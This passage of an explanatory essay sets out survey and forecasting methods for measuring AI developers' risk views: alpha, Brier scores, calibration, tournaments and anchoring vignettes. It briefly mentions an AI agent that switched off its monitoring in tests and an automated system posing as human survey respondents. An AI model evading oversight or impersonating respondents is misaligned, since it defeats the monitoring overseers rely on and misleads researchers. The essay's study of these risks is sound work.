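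Survey answers may also come from a language model. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) studied online workers paid to summarize research abstracts and estimated from their keystrokes and text that 33% to 46% had used a language model. Summarizing is a more tempting task to hand over than ticking boxes, but models can now do both. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent that answered surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks.

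Neither study measured how often AI developers delegate surveys to AI. Developers have easy access to agents that can fill in a web form, and a busy engineer might hand over a dull questionnaire without meaning to deceive anyone. The attention check that removed 14 of the 239 people who completed the infrastructure survey would do little to screen out answers from a current model.

Machine-written answers can inflate both a scale's scores and its alpha. Suppose the real respondents to a seven-item scale average 4 out of 5 on each item, with a standard deviation of 1 and correlations of .25 between items. Alpha is .70. If models then fill in a fifth of the questionnaires and give every item a 5, the average rises to 4.2 and alpha to .81. A researcher would overestimate both how responsible the workforce is and how reliable the scale is.

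Checking identities or recording keystrokes makes it harder to submit a machine's answers, but also gives employees more reason to fear exposure and answer less candidly. An outside organization can limit the survey to employees by handing out single-use codes at random, without recording who has which code, but the codes don't show whether employees filled in the form themselves. Paper questionnaires in a supervised room would largely solve that problem, and respondents could roll a physical die for the sensitive questions. However, colleagues would see who attended, and remote staff would be left out.

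## Whether developers' stated risk views can be calibrated

Suppose every developer at a company answers a survey frankly, and their average estimate is a 10% chance of a serious loss-of-control accident in the next five years. The survey still wouldn't show whether 10% is about right, which is a question of calibration. If the developers had instead rated the risk from "slight" to "serious," the survey also wouldn't show whether they all meant the same thing by "serious."

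A high alpha doesn't show that developers' risk estimates are accurate or that developers mean the same thing by "serious". If 100 developers estimated the chances of ten kinds of incident and someone then added 30 percentage points to every answer, the differences between developers would not change, so alpha would stay the same. But at most one of the two sets of answers could match how often the incidents happen. Similarly, a developer who calls every hazard serious and a colleague who reserves the word for mass deaths can both be consistent in their answers.

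Saeri and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4% for the Delphi panel's 21.5% estimate for dangerous AI capabilities. The interval describes uncertainty about the experts' average opinion. Its narrowness doesn't show that the estimate is accurate, because the experts could agree closely and all be wrong.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the forecast, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

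$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | .81 | .01 |
| 30% | .49 | .09 |
| 50% | .25 | .25 |

People can expect the best score, which is the lowest, by reporting what they believe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance of an outage. If she reports 30%, her expected score is .3 × .49 + .7 × .09 = .21. If she reports 10% to look calm, it is .3 × .81 + .7 × .01 = .25, and if she exaggerates to 50%, it is also .25. In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If the score used the absolute difference instead of its square, the developer would do best by reporting 0%.

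Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose 20 of 100 possible incidents happen. A developer who gave each one a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of .16, but those forecasts don't show which incidents were more likely. A colleague who gave 80% to 20 incidents, of which 16 happened, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happened, is equally well calibrated and has a better (lower) score of .07.

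Judging one person's calibration takes many questions. A well-calibrated developer who gives 20% to each of 20 unrelated events will see four happen on average, but anything from one to seven would be unsurprising. A developer who gives 20% to events that happen 35% of the time would see seven on average, so 20 questions often aren't enough to tell the two developers apart.

### Why a catastrophe cannot be scored

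Suppose Ruth and Owen, the two developers with the same responsibility score, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 20% and 0.1%. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, in which case Ruth's Brier score will be .04 and Owen's .000001 (lower is better). But survival would be weak evidence that Owen was right, because Ruth also thought it was likely. It is only about 1.25 times as probable on his view as on hers (.999 / .8).

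Calibration requires a set of comparable events, and extinction can happen only once. Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have a similar problem. None of them has resolved, so there is no record by which to judge forecasters, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction. The report also cites an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

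Researchers could instead reward people for predicting each other's answers, since they can check those predictions as soon as the survey closes. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about whether computers will ever have experiences of their own, based part of its payments on such predictions. On one question, AI research and policy experts predicted that their group's median answer would be 32%, but it was 50%.

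This method tests knowledge of opinion, so it has the same weakness as alpha. If everyone in a group is wrong about a risk, the person who best predicts the group's view still gets the highest reward. The question is worth asking at a company anyway, because it could reveal that staff underestimate how worried their colleagues are. But researchers need to keep the answers separate from the respondents' own probabilities. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise a report after an error about a question that asked respondents to predict others' views.

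### Forecasts that researchers have scored

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts on AI and other threats and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-run predictions. They exchanged arguments for months and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' median estimates as a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the superforecasters.

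The experts were unusual for their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had given to what AI then achieved:

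| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, but they were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so a company would probably learn more from its staff's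 median forecast than from any one person's.

A survey at the turn of 2025 came closer to testing AI developers. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 421 people forecast where AI would stand by the end of 2025. Of these, 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, most with five years or less. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value.

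| Question | Intervals given | Contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 149 | 86.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 146 | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 130 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 132 | 76.5% |
| Revenue of three AI companies | 111 | 57.7% |
| Public concern about technology | 111 | 73.0% |

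Overall, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the true value, close to the ideal of 80%. The respondents were overconfident about revenue and, less severely, about Cybench. But the 906 intervals are closer to seven independent tests than to 906, because everyone who answered a question was judged by the same outcome. Intervals were also optional, and the minority who gave them may have been unusually careful.

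The same survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and all three ratings rose. The Brier scores are .16, .12 and .49, which average .26, slightly worse than the .25 from forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone, but they show that researchers can score forecasts about dangerous capabilities, not only benchmark results. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category, which is a drawback of relying on a company's own ratings.

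The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public for new forecasts at regular intervals over three years. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters expected AI agents to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but agents reached that level in April. Todd, who is on the panel, had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September.

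Todd also cites results from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, some of which are now public. The median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, so his article does not score the panel systematically, but the misses he describes are large and mostly in one direction. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI "a forecasting anomaly," a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail. If an event given a 5% chance happens, that proves little, since such events should happen one time in twenty. A series of such misses is stronger evidence of poor calibration, but a single error about the overall pace of AI could have caused all of these, so they are weaker evidence than their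 number suggests.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament gives little support for trusting Ruth's estimate of extinction risk more than Owen's, even if she is better than he is at predicting next year's benchmarks and incidents. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected it later.

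The tournament result is less conclusive than it seems because only some of the 38 questions concerned AI. Others covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and bioweapons. A score that mixes these subjects is a noisy measure of how well someone understands AI, and noise weakens correlations. The institute says the evidence is limited "so far" and plans to look again when more questions resolve in 2030.

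A deeper problem is that people who disagree about catastrophe may agree about the next few years. The tournament's most and least concerned participants gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two developers expect the same benchmark scores next year, the results cannot show which of them is right about 2100.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the danger depended on systems that don't exist yet. Similarly, a geologist can expect a major earthquake within the century without expecting one this year.

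The best argument for using short-run forecasts is that some of them concern steps on the way to the long-run outcome. In the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, participants estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

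| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If these were the only two possibilities, someone who accepted the figures and gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. By 2030, they would know which kind of progress had occurred and would need to revise their estimate to about 10% or 2%. Researchers could score the forecast about progress, but not the 10% figure, which is where Ruth and Owen are likely to disagree most.

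Smaller disasters can provide a partial test of forecasts about AI risk. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Several such events would show whether forecasters understand how AI accidents happen, but not whether the worst accidents would spread beyond anyone's control.

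Short-run results are therefore better for identifying poor forecasters than for confirming good ones. If a developer repeatedly puts the chance of an incident at 1% and such incidents happen every few months, her 1% estimate for extinction deserves little trust. An excellent record on such incidents shows that a developer understands current systems, but much of the long-run risk depends on future ones.

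### What respondents mean by "serious risk"

Many surveys use words or rating scales instead of probabilities. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and three colleagues introduced anchoring vignettes to check whether people use such scales in the same way. Respondents rate their own situation and several short descriptions of other cases. Since everyone reads the same cases, differences in how people rate them should show how each person uses the scale.

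In one of King's examples, respondents in China rated their say in government higher than respondents in Mexico did, although Mexico had competitive elections. After the researchers used the vignettes to adjust the ratings, the order reversed.

Suppose Mina and Tom rate the risk from the model they work on, from 1 (no risk) to 7 (extremely serious), along with three fixed cases:

| Case | Mina | Tom |
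|---|---|---|
| A chatbot sometimes offers the wrong refund, but staff check every payment | 1 | 4 |
| A coding agent can change live hospital software, and reviewers miss some of its errors | 3 | 6 |
| An agent that controls a power grid has twice switched off its monitoring in tests | 6 | 7 |
| The model they work on | 4 | 5 |

Tom gives their model a higher risk rating than Mina does, but he places it between the chatbot and the hospital agent, while she places it between the hospital agent and the power grid agent. She sees the model as more dangerous than he does, and his rating is higher because he uses higher numbers.

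The adjustment depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for the fixed cases as for their own. Vignette equivalence means everyone sees the same level of risk in each case, apart from random error, even if they rate it differently.

Tests of these assumptions have had mixed results. Arthur van Soest and colleagues (2011) asked Irish students to rate their own drinking and that of fictional people. Adjusting the students' self-ratings for how they rated the fictional people made them agree better with how much the students said they drank. Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) tested the method on older people in England, using measures of memory and physical ability, and rejected both assumptions. However, a weaker test did not reject response consistency for memory and related abilities.

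AI developers could easily violate both assumptions. Tom might rate a fictional company's agent frankly but play down the risk from his own employer's model, which would break response consistency. Vignette equivalence could fail in the power grid case, because a developer who sees AI as a tool may think the agent had a software bug, while one who sees it as an agent may think it was trying to avoid oversight. The adjustment would treat this disagreement about danger as a difference in how they use numbers, and so remove part of what the survey was supposed to measure.

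Vignettes with undisputed facts reduce this problem. For example, researchers could specify that an agent's errors cause a one-day blackout about once every ten years. They can also check whether nearly everyone ranks the vignettes in the same order. If many developers rank the hospital agent above the power grid agent, the vignettes don't provide a common standard.

Asking for a percentage avoids disputes over the word "serious," but wording can still affect the answers, as the AI Impacts surveys show. When the tournament's organizers asked the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds, though the examples shown with the question may also have contributed to the difference. Experts may be less sensitive to the format, but a company should use the same one every year.

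### A combined questionnaire

A questionnaire for AI developers could keep the four parts of a safety attitude separate and report each one separately. This outline splits probability into near-term and long-run questions and adds one about colleagues' views:

| Part | Example | Can outcomes score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term probability | What is the chance that outside testers will get past our agent monitoring by June 30? | Yes, within months |
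| Long-run probability | What is the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100? | Not usefully |
| Colleagues' views | What will the median answer to the last question be? | Yes, but only as knowledge of opinion |
| Values | How long a delay would you accept to prevent an accident that kills 100 people? | No |
| Duty | Several statements about who must act when a test finds a fault | No |
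| Intentions | If our next model fails a safety test, what is the chance that you will ask for a delay? | Partly |

Only the duty part needs a multi-item scale, with its own evidence of reliability and validity. If the company also asks for ratings of "serious risk," it should include vignettes. Agree-or-disagree statements such as Field's "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" do not fit any one part well. Someone could agree because the risks are unlikely, because other problems matter more, or because newspapers exaggerate, and no event could show that the answer was wrong.

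The near-term questions need exact rules for deciding the outcome. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that vague wording can make it impossible to judge a forecast afterwards. Even careful wording leaves close calls. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

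Forecasting questions are also poor tests when staff can control the outcomes. Developers who forecast few incidents could report fewer of them, and a company that improves its monitoring may record more incidents while becoming safer. An outside group should judge the outcomes where possible, and the forecasts should cover a mix of incidents, test results and capabilities. With 20 questions every six months, a company would have 80 outcomes after two years. That might be enough for a rough check of the developers' calibration as a group, as long as the questions don't all depend on the same event.

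Researchers can score near-term forecasts without names if each person keeps the same random code. Scoring intentions is harder, because someone would have to link each person's answers to what that person did. Comparing the group's average answer with the total number who acted protects staff better. If 100 developers give an average chance of 80% that they would ask for a delay after a failed test, and only 30 ask for one after the next failure, the group predicted its own conduct badly. Researchers could not tell from the totals whether the other 70 had exaggerated in the survey, changed their minds under pressure or decided that one of the 30 had already made the case.
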